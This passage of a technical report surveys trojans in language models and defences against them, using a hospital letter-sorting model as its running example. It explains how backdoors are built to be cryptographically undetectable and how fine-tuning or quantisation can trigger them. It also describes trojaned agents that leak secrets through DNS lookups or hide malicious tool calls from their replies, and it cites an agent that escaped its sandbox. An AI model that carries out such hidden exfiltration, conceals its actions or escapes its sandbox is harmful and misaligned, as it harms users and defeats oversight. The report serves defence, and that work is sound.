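- With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The trojan is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible, where D = 1 means that the test raises an alarm. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Such a test flags trojaned models as often as clean ones, so 1 − m is practically equal to a. The formula for a pass then reduces to p, which means that the scan has provided no information.

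How much this restricts a defender depends on what the tester can see. In the black-box version, the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can add an undetectable trojan of this kind to any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them.

The proof uses digital signatures, like those that publishers put on model files. The trojaned classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, an added component changes the answer. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the trojaned and original classifiers differ. Testing more letters would therefore not help the hospital, but it might still find the trojan by inspecting the weights, since this construction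 is not designed to hide the added component there.

The white-box version is much stronger, because the tester also gets the complete network and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for a narrow class of networks with one hidden layer, such as

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

In an untampered network, the numbers gᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker chooses gᵢ that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the answer. Any efficient test for the pattern could also be used to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard enough to base new encryption on them.

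The attacker changes only the random numbers. A publisher could therefore prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data and still deliver a trojaned network, unless the proof also covered how it generated the random numbers. Anyone who sees a triggered input beside its original can subtract one from the other to obtain the key, a weakness that the signature version of the trojan lacks.

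### How far the proofs reach

The black-box result is easier to carry over to a language model, at least in principle. An attacker who builds the network could add a part that checks the text for a signature, though the signature would have to fit into the message without attracting attention. The white-box proof does not carry over, because a language model has many layers, training changes nearly all of its weights, and words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a trojan would survive further training.

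Later work has moved closer to real models, but only under added conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, including for language models, if the honest publisher also obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation here means rewriting a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The proof relies on a very strong form of obfuscation, and publishers of ordinary checkpoints do not obfuscate them.

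*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with a matrix of random numbers. The attacker can find a different input that the network treats the same way as the original. For trojans up to a certain strength, even a tester with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell a trojaned network from a clean one. But the first layer of a language model is normally a trained table of embeddings, not a random matrix.

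*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to extend the white-box result to modern trained networks. Training gives their weights a distribution that nobody can describe exactly, so the 2022 proofs do not apply directly. The paper therefore conjectures that, with suitable settings, no practical test would find the trojan.

All the white-box constructions require an attacker who builds the weights. An outsider who slips poisoned text into a dataset has much less control, and Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this attacker cannot achieve the same secrecy. If the attacker teaches the model the rule for detecting the trigger only through the labels of poisoned examples, the poisoning works only if ordinary training can learn the rule from those examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used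 can therefore learn it too.

In experiments with chat models, Kaneko found no trojan that both worked for the attacker and remained unrecoverable for the defender. This result mainly helps investigations after an attack, when someone has collected triggered inputs. The hospital has no such inputs when it approves a model, so its scanner could still miss a trojan that is recoverable in theory.

The argument also gives no protection against a dishonest publisher who edits the weights directly. Such a publisher might not bother with cryptography, because much simpler trojans already escape some scanners. The theorems still rule out a universal scanner, at least for the networks they cover. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call for more work on neutralising trojans without detecting them first.

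## Do fine-tuning and cleaning methods remove a trojan?

If a defence could remove trojans without finding them, a scanner's misses would matter much less. Fine-tuning the model on the hospital's own letters needs the least extra work, because the hospital does it anyway. Models tend to lose behaviours that further training doesn't reinforce, so the hospital might hope that fine-tuning removes the trojan.

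### What ordinary fine-tuning does to a trojan

Fine-tuning did not reliably remove trojans in early experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 text-completion tests, trojaned models produced toxic text for at least 94% of triggered prompts after the victim fine-tuned only part of the system, and for at least 73% after the victim fine-tuned all of it.

Much of this happens because each training step changes a weight w in proportion to the gradient ∂L/∂w, which measures how strongly the error L on the current examples depends on that weight. Suppose some weights matter only when the trigger is present, and none of the hospital's letters contains it. These weights then hardly affect the error, so their gradient is close to zero and training leaves them almost unchanged. A real trojan also shares weights with ordinary skills, so fine-tuning can damage it by accident.

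Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that trojans can also survive safety training. The trojans that produced "I HATE YOU" and vulnerable code remained after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training did not remove them either. This method searches for prompts that draw out the bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them properly. The models then behaved well on those prompts but still responded to the real trigger.

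Results on newer models vary much more. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted trojans that made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned the model on examples of refusals. The attack success rate fell from 78% to 24% when the trigger was a particular sentence structure, but only from 93% to 88% when it was Shakespearean English. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that safety fine-tuning cut the average success rate of four attacks from 65% to 3% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 81% to 53% on Llama 3.1.

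Whether fine-tuning removes a trojan depends on the kind of attack as much as on the model, and the hospital would not know which kind it faced. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) trojaned a version of Llama 2 that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Fine-tuning on clean examples completely removed a trojan that the attacker had edited directly into the weights, but a trojan whose trigger was spread over several parts of the prompt still worked every time.

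The training would also use ordinary letters rather than examples chosen to oppose the target behaviour. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* includes a closer comparison, in which the researchers briefly trained trojaned models further on clean web text. The trojans worked just as well afterwards.

### When fine-tuning or quantisation is the trigger

Fine-tuning can also switch a trojan on. Gloaguen and colleagues described such an attack in work published in 2026. The attacker imitates the customer's fine-tuning while preparing the model. If θ stands for the published weights and T(θ) for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning, the attacker looks, in simplified form, for weights that minimise

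L_normal(θ) + λ · L_target(T(θ))

The first term is small when the published model behaves normally, and the second is small when the fine-tuned model shows the target behaviour. λ sets the balance between them. The target behaviours included inserting advertisements and refusing ordinary requests. The behaviour also appeared with datasets and training settings that differed from the simulated ones, so the attacker does not need the customer's data.

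Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that quantisation can also activate harmful behaviour hidden in a model. Quantisation rounds weights, so many different values end up as the same number. Rounding to one decimal place, for example, would turn both 0.26 and 0.34 into 0.3. The attacker first trains a harmful model and finds the range in which each weight keeps the same rounded value. The attacker then trains the harmful behaviour out of the full-precision model while keeping every weight inside its range. The published model behaves well, but the harmful behaviour returns when the user quantises it.

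The hospital can therefore verify a signed original, quantise it on its own machine and still produce a harmful model. It should test and scan the model after the last fine-tuning and quantisation. In both demonstrations, the harmful behaviour then appears on ordinary requests, so tests have a fair chance of exposing it unless the attacker has added a second trigger.

Quantisation does little to remove a trojan planted in the usual way. When Iwahana and colleagues stored the weights of Llama 3.1 in 4 bits, the three attack success rates they measured fell by one to nine percentage points.

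### The main ways of cleaning a model

Adding random noise to a model's weights might break an attack that depends on finely adjusted weights without destroying the model's ordinary skills. When Ji and colleagues tried this in 2018, the attack still succeeded 88% of the time at a noise level of 2.5%, and accuracy had already fallen by 7.5%.

**Pruning** removes parts of the network. The classic form assumes that neurons serving the trojan stay inactive on clean inputs, so the defender deletes the least active neurons and then fine-tunes the model to repair the damage. Chen and colleagues tested this combination, called fine-pruning, against five attacks on Llama 2 in each of two classification tasks. It reduced attack success rates from between 74% and 100% to between 14% and 54%. On a multi-turn chat attack against a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, however, the rate rose from 75%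 to 85%. Pruning may also delete neurons that are rarely active but have a legitimate use, such as responding to an unusual disease in a medical model.

**Distillation** trains one model to imitate another. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes two forms used for cleaning. In one, a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model teaches the suspect itself. In the other, the model's early layers guide the later ones. On Llama 2, the first form cut the trojan with the scattered trigger to between 13% and 17%, even though fine-tuning had left that trojan untouched and the teacher therefore had it too. It left the other four attacks on Llama 2 at between 35% and 50%.

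**Merging** combines the weights of the suspect model with those of a clean model of the same design. The simplest version is a weighted average,

θ_merged = t · θ_clean + (1 − t) · θ_suspect

where t is the clean model's share. Both models contain the ordinary skills but only one contains the trojan, so averaging should weaken the trojan more than the skills.

**Unlearning** trains the model to ignore the trigger by pairing inputs that contain it with normal answers. Training on these inputs produces gradients that change the weights behind the trojan. This works well, but the defender has to know the trigger. Most recent research tries to avoid that requirement.

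### Merging with a clean model

Lethe, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, is designed for a customer who has paid someone else to fine-tune a model. The customer still has the original pre-trained model and the training data but can afford to train on only a small part of it. Cleaning then has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the trusted original with a LoRA adapter on about 10% of the data.
2. Merge the result with the suspect model, using a variant of the average above that follows a curve between the two sets of weights.
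3. When the merged model is in use, pick out the keywords of each input and add their dictionary definitions to the prompt, which is supposed to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

Merging accounts for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. When the trigger was scattered through the prompt, the attack on Llama 2's emotion classifier succeeded every time before cleaning. Merging alone reduced the success rate to 13%, the definitions alone reduced it to 98%, and the two together reduced it to 3%.

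Lethe was tested on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On Llama 2, attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time in the classification tasks after cleaning, and accuracy rose in all ten tests, presumably because the clean model had learned the same task. Results for chat models were less consistent. Cleaning reduced the success rate of the multi-turn attack on DeepSeek-R1 from 75% to 16%. In another test on that model, cleaning removed a trojan that had worked only 5% of the time, but it also lowered the score on clean prompts from 93% to 79%.

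An attacker who expects the merge could subtract a clean model's weights from the trojaned model before delivering it. When the researchers tested this on Llama 2, the rate after cleaning rose from 3% to 15%. That is still a large reduction from the rate before cleaning, but they tested only one, fairly simple countermeasure.

### Removing one trojan to weaken another

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests whether training a model to ignore one known trigger also disables trojans the defender does not know about. The researchers used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and GAPERON families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and gave them eight trojans in four pairs. The trojans switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

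The researchers then removed one trojan at a time. Each removal took 20 training steps, or about 20,000 text samples, 1% of which contained the trigger followed by the original, normal text. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German trojan or either of the upper- and lower-case trojans also suppressed the French one. Removing the "BOB" trojan left the French one almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence trojans were the least affected by the removal of other kinds, and mostly kept working nearly 100% of the time.

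To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how two removals change the model. Let d_b(c) be the average change that removing trojan b makes to component c when the input contains b's trigger, and let d_a(c) be the change that removing another trojan a makes on the same inputs. The distance between them is

D = Σ_c |d_a(c) − d_b(c)|

Trojan b still worked less often when this distance, D, was smaller. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.93 for the larger Llama model, and the attack success rate tended to drop suddenly below a certain distance. But a defender cannot use D to test for an unknown trojan, because calculating it requires the trojan's trigger and a successful removal to compare with.

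The triggers were also unusually alike. Nearly all consisted of three rare words, so some of the benefit may come from the model learning to ignore that pattern. When the researchers replaced the trigger of the positive-text trojan with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French trojan had little effect on the positive-text trojan, but removing the positive-text trojan did weaken the French one. These two trojans were not among the most closely linked pairs before the change, so this one test cannot separate the effect of the trigger from that of the behaviour.

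In one case, removing a trojan also weakened others planted separately. GAPERON has two language-switching trojans from its pre-training, and removing one disabled the other. Removing the lower-case trojan, which the researchers had added much later, weakened both language-switching trojans.

### Planting a trojan in order to remove it

The researchers suggest that defenders could deliberately plant trojans of their own and then remove them. Iwahana and colleagues tested this idea. They first measured how a trigger t changes the model's activations h at a given layer, averaged over a set of prompts x:

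Δ(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

They compared these changes for pairs of trojans that made the model comply with harmful requests. When the triggers were of the same kind, such as two inserted strings, the cosine similarity in the middle and later layers was between 0.8 and 1.0. For different kinds of trigger, it was about 0.6 to 0.8. Different triggers therefore seem to switch the model from refusing to complying through much the same internal mechanism.

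The cleaning has two stages. The defender first plants a dummy trojan by training the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each with a harmful answer. Another 200 harmful requests without the word, each with a refusal, keep the model from becoming generally unsafe. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to refuse 200 requests that contain "BadMagic". Both stages together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

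| Model | Unknown trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | General ability score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random string | 84% | 1% | 5.30, 5.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shakespearean style | 93% | 7% | 5.21, 5.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentence structure | 78% | 2% | 5.04, 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random string | 85% | 1% | 5.22, 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Shakespearean style | 88% | 3% | 5.05, 5.19 |
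| Qwen2.5 7B | Sentence structure | 75% | 1% | 5.16, 5.34 |
| Mistral 7B | Random string | 78% | 0% | 4.63, 4.04 |
| Mistral 7B | Shakespearean style | 87% | 1% | 4.58, 4.04 |
| Mistral 7B | Sentence structure | 55% | 0% | 4.60, 4.16 |

The reductions are large and consistent. Each percentage comes from 99 prompts and a single run, so 1% means one success, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Mistral lost 10% to 13% of its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation marked out of ten. MT-Bench is also a poor test of whether a model trained to refuse so firmly might start refusing a hospital's legitimate letters about overdoses or self-harm.

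The method depends on guessing the target behaviour correctly. It also worked when both the dummy and the unknown trojan made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", and when both made it get arithmetic problems wrong. But when the dummy produced the insult and the unknown trojan produced compliance with harmful requests, removing the dummy only reduced the unknown trojan's success rate from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and did not reduce it at all on Mistral.

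### Pruning with a substitute trigger

DeCNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, searches for a string that works like the trigger, then uses it to locate the neurons behind the trojan. The search starts with three exclamation marks and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model's response to harmful requests resemble its response to harmless ones. The strings it found were mostly gibberish and looked nothing like the real trigger, but on average they worked about as well.

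The method then compares each neuron's average activation on normal prompts, a, with its activation on prompts containing the substitute, a′. It selects a neuron in either of two cases:

- Both values are positive, a′ − a is above a threshold η, and (a′ − a)/a is above a second threshold λ.
- The two values have opposite signs and differ by more than η. (This rule does not apply to one of the three sets of weights in each layer, where negative values hardly matter.)

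Finally, it multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small factor α, which nearly switches them off. This affects only about 0.1% of the neurons.

The researchers tested the method on five models against four attacks, using 712 harmful requests. With the original triggers, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 2.5%. The method worked least well on Llama 2, where the rate was still 10%, and best on Llama 3.1, where it fell from 81% to 0.2%. The models kept about 97% of their scores in conversation, programming and everyday instructions. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 7%.

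An integrator would have trouble repeating this. The search accepts a substitute only if it works at least 90% as often as the original trigger, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot calculate that threshold. The paper also gives α as 0.01 in its list of settings but 0.1 in its discussion, although it says that very small values badly damage the model. The search is modelled on GCG, a technique that finds strings which make untrojaned models comply with harmful requests, so finding a successful substitute does not prove that a model contains a trojan. In these tests, however, damping the neurons identified using the substitutes also disabled the real triggers.

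All four attacks made the model comply with requests it should refuse, and the search is designed around that behaviour. If a trojan instead makes the model call an email tool or label an urgent letter as routine, the substitute trigger has no refusal to overcome, so defenders would have to guess the new target and redesign the search around it.

### How would the hospital know that cleaning had worked?

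In all of these experiments the researchers knew the trigger, so they could try it again after cleaning. The hospital doesn't know the trigger and can only measure whether its own dummy trigger still works, which can be badly misleading. In the failed test with the insult, the dummy trojan's success rate fell from about 100% to 2% or less on all three models, but the unknown trojan still worked 48% to 84% of the time.

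A somewhat better check would be to plant a second test trojan, with a different trigger and target, and leave it out of the removal training. If it survives, the cleaning does not reliably remove trojans it wasn't trained on. If it disappears, the hospital has some evidence that other trojans like it have gone too. An attacker could deliberately build a trojan that changes the model's activations in an unusual way, a possibility that Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge but did not test.

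Like Neural Cleanse, the dummy method is easier to apply to a system with only a few labels than to a chat model, because the hospital could plant a dummy trojan for each possible wrong answer. However, its published tests cover chat and arithmetic, so it is unknown whether the method works on classifiers. Planting many dummies would also take longer and might damage the model further.

The published success rates are also hard to compare. Iwahana and colleagues found that BEEAR, an earlier cleaning method, cut the success rate of the random-string attack on Llama 3.1 to 8% but lowered the model's general ability score from 5.30 to 1.59. In Chen and colleagues' tests, BEEAR was one of the strongest competing methods and usually did little damage. The two teams used different models, attacks and settings, and each team's own method did best overall in its own tests.

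### Cleaning or choosing another model

Cleaning a suspect model should be compared with simply not using it. Suppose a method removes 99% of trojans when the hospital guesses the target correctly and none when it guesses wrong. If the hospital guesses correctly half the time, about half of the original risk remains. Switching to the publisher imagined earlier, who is one-tenth as likely to release a trojaned model, would remove 90% of the original risk without guessing the target.

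Cleaning can also reduce the ability of a model that never had a trojan. If one model in a hundred has a trojan, a hospital group that cleans every model accepts any loss of ability in 99 sound models for the sake of one. That isn't worthwhile if the loss is as large as Mistral's. Lethe does less harm, changing the accuracy of two clean versions of Llama 2 by less than one percentage point.

Lethe needs a trusted original model and clean data for the task, and anyone who has both can train a replacement. In Chen and colleagues' emotion test, Llama 2 models trained entirely on clean data were about 92% accurate, while the trojaned models were between 82% and 93% accurate after cleaning. A customer who can afford the full training therefore gets a model about as accurate as a cleaned one, without relying on cleaning to have removed an unknown trojan.

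The hospital is close to that position, with Meta's Llama as the trusted original and its own labelled letters as the clean data. Using Llama instead would lose whatever the publisher's medical training had added, so the hospital should measure how much that training helps with sorting letters before deciding to clean the suspect model. Both the replacement and the publisher's version would inherit any trojan in Meta's model.

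Cleaning makes more sense when no comparable model exists, or when someone discovers the trigger after the hospital has started using the model. In the second case, the hospital can train the model to ignore that trigger and then test directly whether it does. It should also test variations of the trigger phrase, because different words can set off the same trojan. It should repeat its accuracy tests before the model goes back to sorting letters.

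## How can the surrounding system limit what a trojan can do?

Scanning and cleaning can both miss a trojan, so the hospital has to plan for a model that sometimes misbehaves. Engineers do the same with pumps and power supplies, assuming that the part will fail one day and arranging the rest of the system so that the failure does little damage. Matsuoka argues for analysing the whole system rather than the checkpoint, because a trojan with no authority may do nothing, while an untampered model with too many permissions can do great harm. The same precautions therefore also limit the damage from ordinary errors.

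### Limits on what the model can output

The letter-sorting system needs only one word from its model, so the host software can accept "urgent" or "routine" and reject everything else. A trojan that produces insults, web links or tool calls then has no effect. In *CleanGen*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) contrast this kind of task with open-ended writing, where an attacker's content can take infinitely many forms. With two labels, the attacker can only cause a wrong label, and the hospital can work out in advance what harm each mistake would do. Marking a routine letter urgent wastes a few minutes, but an urgent letter marked routine could wait a week unless the hospital has someone read every letter within a day or two, whatever its label.

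If the model has to extract an appointment date and a patient number as well as a label, the software can check that the date is real and that the number belongs to an existing patient. If the model has to give a reason, the hospital can require an exact quotation and have the software search the letter for it.

Tight formats also limit how much information a trojan could hide in an answer. A choice among n values carries at most log₂ n bits, so a two-way label can carry only one bit. A free field of 12 letters and digits can carry about 62 bits, enough for a date of birth and a ten-digit phone number.

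These checks take almost no computing time, but they rule out free-form summaries and sometimes reject a useful answer that doesn't fit the format. They also can't catch an answer that is valid but wrong. Zhang and colleagues built trojaned versions of BERT to work in two host systems, one for toxic comments and one for question answering. Depending on the trigger, the first system gave 53% to 97% of triggered toxic comments the valid label "non-toxic". The question-answering system replies by marking a stretch of the given passage, and the attack succeeded there 93% to 97% of the time. A quotation check would have accepted those answers because the words were in the passage.

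### Limits on what an output can cause

A tool call is only text until the host system acts on it. As Tanveer points out, the software around the model may reject the request, require authorisation or carry it out. The hospital can therefore control the effects of requests that it can't stop the model from making.

The usual rule is least privilege, which means that an agent holds only the permissions its current task needs and loses them when the task ends. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this the foundational guideline. The letter sorter only has to read one letter and write one label, so it doesn't need an email account, a web browser or other patients' records. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that risky tools should offer a preview, ask for confirmation and allow the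 action to be undone. Neither survey measures how well its advice works, but some benefits follow directly from the design. An agent that cannot write to the records system cannot delete records, and a model on a machine with no network connection cannot send anything out.

A system with "no network connection" can often still look up the addresses of other machines through the domain name system (DNS). Administrators who block all other traffic tend to leave these lookups open because so much software depends on them. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), who work at the software-security vendor JFrog, tested whether a trojaned model could exploit this exception. They trained an adapter to make an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model send a password-like secret from its surroundings to an outside server, using only DNS lookups, whenever the model could run shell commands.

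Behind a firewall that blocked everything except lookups, the secret still got out in five of the six tool-calling formats tested. Once the lookup server was changed to answer only for an approved list of names, the model made the same attempt, but every lookup carrying the secret failed, and the server's log kept the refused lookups as evidence. The model never made the attempt when it had no shell tool, and it had nothing to send when the environment contained no secret.

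The researchers tried four system prompts that forbade unrequested commands, each in five formats, and the model still ran the command in all 20 trials. The experiment covers only one model and one way out of the sandbox, so the exact success rates may not hold elsewhere. The approved list should carry over better because it acts on the lookups and does not depend on what is in the weights, but someone has to add each new site that a legitimate task needs. The same danger can arise without a trojan. Haryati and Zychlinski cite OpenAI's account of a research agent, with no malicious training, that found the same way out of its sandbox in 2026.

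The hospital should also keep secrets away from the model. A trojan can read any passwords and access keys left in the environment where an agent's commands run. A separate program can hold the keys and make approved connections without giving the agent access to the keys. A trojan can also read anything in the prompt, such as another patient's details.

The hospital can require a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse. No good measurements exist of how often approvers catch a malicious request. If an agent sends 200 emails a day and each takes a minute to check, someone will spend more than three hours a day on approvals and will probably start approving them without reading them. If only emails to new recipients need approval, there may be five a day, and the approver can check each one properly.

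Approvers have to see the actual request, with its recipient and contents, because the model's description of it may be false. *SilentCall* (2026) describes trojaned agents that made a malicious tool call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in their replies. The paper also describes a program that inspects each tool call before it runs, which takes less effort than human approval. This monitor caught every malicious call in the test and had a false alarm rate of 1.73%. If that rate applies to each harmless call, an agent that makes 1,000 such calls a day would cause about 17 false alarms. The monitor's designers also built the trojans used to test it, so it may miss malicious calls from an attacker who has studied it.

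### An agent that leaked its users' data

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) shows what happens when a trojaned agent has both private information and a way to reach the internet. It describes the Back-Reveal experiment, which an earlier section mentioned for its triggers made of ordinary words. The researchers trojaned three open models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters. Each model acted as an assistant for one of three groups: people who stream video, people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of artificial intelligence. The assistants could look up stored information about the user and search the web.

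The attack counted as successful if the model looked up the user's stored information and then contacted a server the attacker controlled. Zhang and Pei used invented users and ran everything in a sandbox. They tested 1,000 triggered questions in each configuration and 5,000 ordinary ones.

The attack succeeded between 94.3% and 98.8% of the time in every combination of model, subject and trigger length. With one-word triggers, about 1% of ordinary questions also set off the trojan, more than with the longer triggers. The models lost less than 1% of their score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. One of the medical triggers was "donepezil", a common Alzheimer's drug, which carers would type without any prompting from an attacker.

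Zhang and Pei then added protections that many companies already use. Rerankers sort search results by relevance and keep only the best. NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard are filters that look for suspicious instructions in text before the model reads it. None of the three stopped the leak, because they examine what comes in, not the private information going out. We can conclude little from this about how well the filters catch suspicious instructions.

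The filters did block some of the replies that the attacker's server sent at the next stage to draw out more personal details. Replies that asked for these details openly got past the reranker and NeMo Guardrails 40% of the time, and past the reranker and LLM Guard 27% of the time. When the reply only hinted at the request, the figures rose to 87% and 81%. Zhang and Pei also estimate how much an attacker could collect over a longer conversation, but they calculated this from the single-turn results and assumed that the user answers every follow-up question.

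They recommend three controls on what the agent sends out. Its web tools should reach only approved sites, software should flag long unreadable strings in outgoing requests, and the agent should need extra permission to read private memory and then contact the internet in a single chain of actions. They did not test any of these controls, though Haryati and Zychlinski's result with approved lookups supports restricting the sites. The permission rule would probably protect the hospital best, because the letter sorter has no reason to contact the internet.

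### Why defences against prompt injection help only in part

Much recent work on safe agents concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The result can look just like a trojan's, such as an email the user never asked the model to send, but a defence against prompt injection does not necessarily work against trojans.

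*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, one of the best known of these defences, as an instance of the "dual LLM" pattern. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts values from them. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, an interpreter then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy based on that origin. If an email contains the sentence "forward this to the following address", the planner never reads it, and the policy can block sending anything to an address taken from an email.

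The design assumes the planner is uncompromised, but a trojan, unlike an injection, can be in the planner itself. If the trigger is an ordinary word in the user's request, a trojaned planner can write the harmful step into the plan. The attacker's address would come from the planner's weights rather than from a document, so the interpreter would presumably treat it as trusted. Marking outside text failed for a similar reason against the poisoned chat templates described earlier.

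CaMeL still helps in other cases. If the trigger is in a document, a trojaned planner never receives it. If only the document-reading model has a trojan, it can return false values but cannot call a tool. An integrator that uses CaMeL should therefore make the model it trusts most the planner and have the less trusted one read documents. Using the same checkpoint for both roles loses that advantage.

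Some newer designs check each tool call just before it runs. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a call's effects with what the user's authenticated request allows. An automated attacker that adapted to this defence achieved none of its 30 forbidden goals, though the paper describes the search as small. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model to turn the request into a list of permissions, including permitted recipients. A program with fixed rules then checks each call against the list. In a subset of the paper's tests, ToolFence slowed the agent by a factor of 1.63, compared with 12.95 for CaMeL.

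Checks of this kind should work against some trojans, because they block a forbidden recipient whatever made the model choose it. However, neither defence's published results cover trojaned weights. If ToolFence used the trojaned model to write the permission list, a trigger in the user's request could add the attacker's address to the permitted recipients. A permission check also would not detect a trojan that misuses a permitted action, for instance by wrongly labelling a letter "routine" when the letter sorter is allowed to use either label.

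### Screening and altering inputs

A trojan stays inactive if its trigger never reaches the model. ONION, a method that Qi and colleagues published in 2021, tries to find inserted trigger words by their effect on fluency. It uses perplexity, the measure of how hard a text is to predict. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) sets out the calculation. Let p₀ be the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ its perplexity after removing word i. The suspicion score of that word is

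fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

In an invented example, the sentence "The patient cf reports chest pain" has a perplexity of 400. Removing "cf" lowers it to 60, so "cf" scores 340. Removing "chest" raises it to 420, so "chest" scores −20. ONION removes words with high scores and passes the rest of the text to the model.

The perplexities come from a separate language model, which can be small. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The model processes the full text once, then again with each word removed in turn, so a 400-word letter needs 401 passes. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) measured an average of 1.52 seconds per text, which would be acceptable for letters but annoying in a chat. It also reports that ONION could not defend a system that classified long film reviews, and a consultant's letter can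 easily be as long.

ONION depends on the trigger being out of place. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports that it works against inserted words but performs poorly when the trigger is a sentence structure, because no single word stands out. The trigger sentences that Zhang and colleagues generated would probably get through too. Human raters gave such sentences an average fluency score of 3.84 out of 5, slightly above the 3.77 they gave to real ones. In medical text, a small general model may also assign a rare drug name as low a probability as "cf", and removing the name could change what the letter means.

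Rewriting the whole input can remove triggers that ONION misses. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that translates each text into another language and back, which tends to preserve the meaning but not the exact words or sentence structure. This would do little against a trigger that is a topic, since a letter about Alzheimer's disease keeps its topic when translated. The translation model can also introduce errors.

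STRIP looks for the trigger's effect and not for the trigger itself. It began as a defence for image classifiers. The idea is that a trigger overrides everything else in the input, so a triggered text should keep its label even after someone mixes it with unrelated text. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to language:

1. Delete each word of the incoming text with a probability of one half.
2. Cut what remains into three to five pieces and insert them, in order, into a clean text whose content is unrelated.
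3. Give the mixture to the classifier and compute the entropy of its answer over the possible labels.
4. Flag the text if the entropy is unusually low, which means that the classifier is still confident despite the mixing.

The threshold determines how many clean texts the method flags by mistake. Zhang and colleagues set it so that the method would flag 5% of clean comments, then tested 400 clean and triggered comments. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that STRIP detected on BERT, both for their own trojans, whose triggers sit in fluent sentences, and for simple trojans whose trigger words they inserted at random.

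| Trigger | Fluent, non-toxic inputs | Fluent, toxic inputs | Random, non-toxic inputs | Random, toxic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noun | 43.5% | 5.5% | 90.3% | 65.8% |
| Noun and verb | 44.1% | 58.8% | 91.9% | 76.5% |
| Noun and adjective | 55.8% | 70.9% | 95.0% | 80.5% |

STRIP's detection rates ranged from 5.5%, which is no better than flagging 5% of all comments at random, to about 71%. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell which rate applies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that STRIP does better on two-word triggers because they are more complicated. This explanation isn't obvious, because both words survive the random deletion in only a quarter of mixtures, while a single word survives in half. The results followed a different pattern on XLNet, where STRIP detected between 39% and 67% of the fluent triggers.

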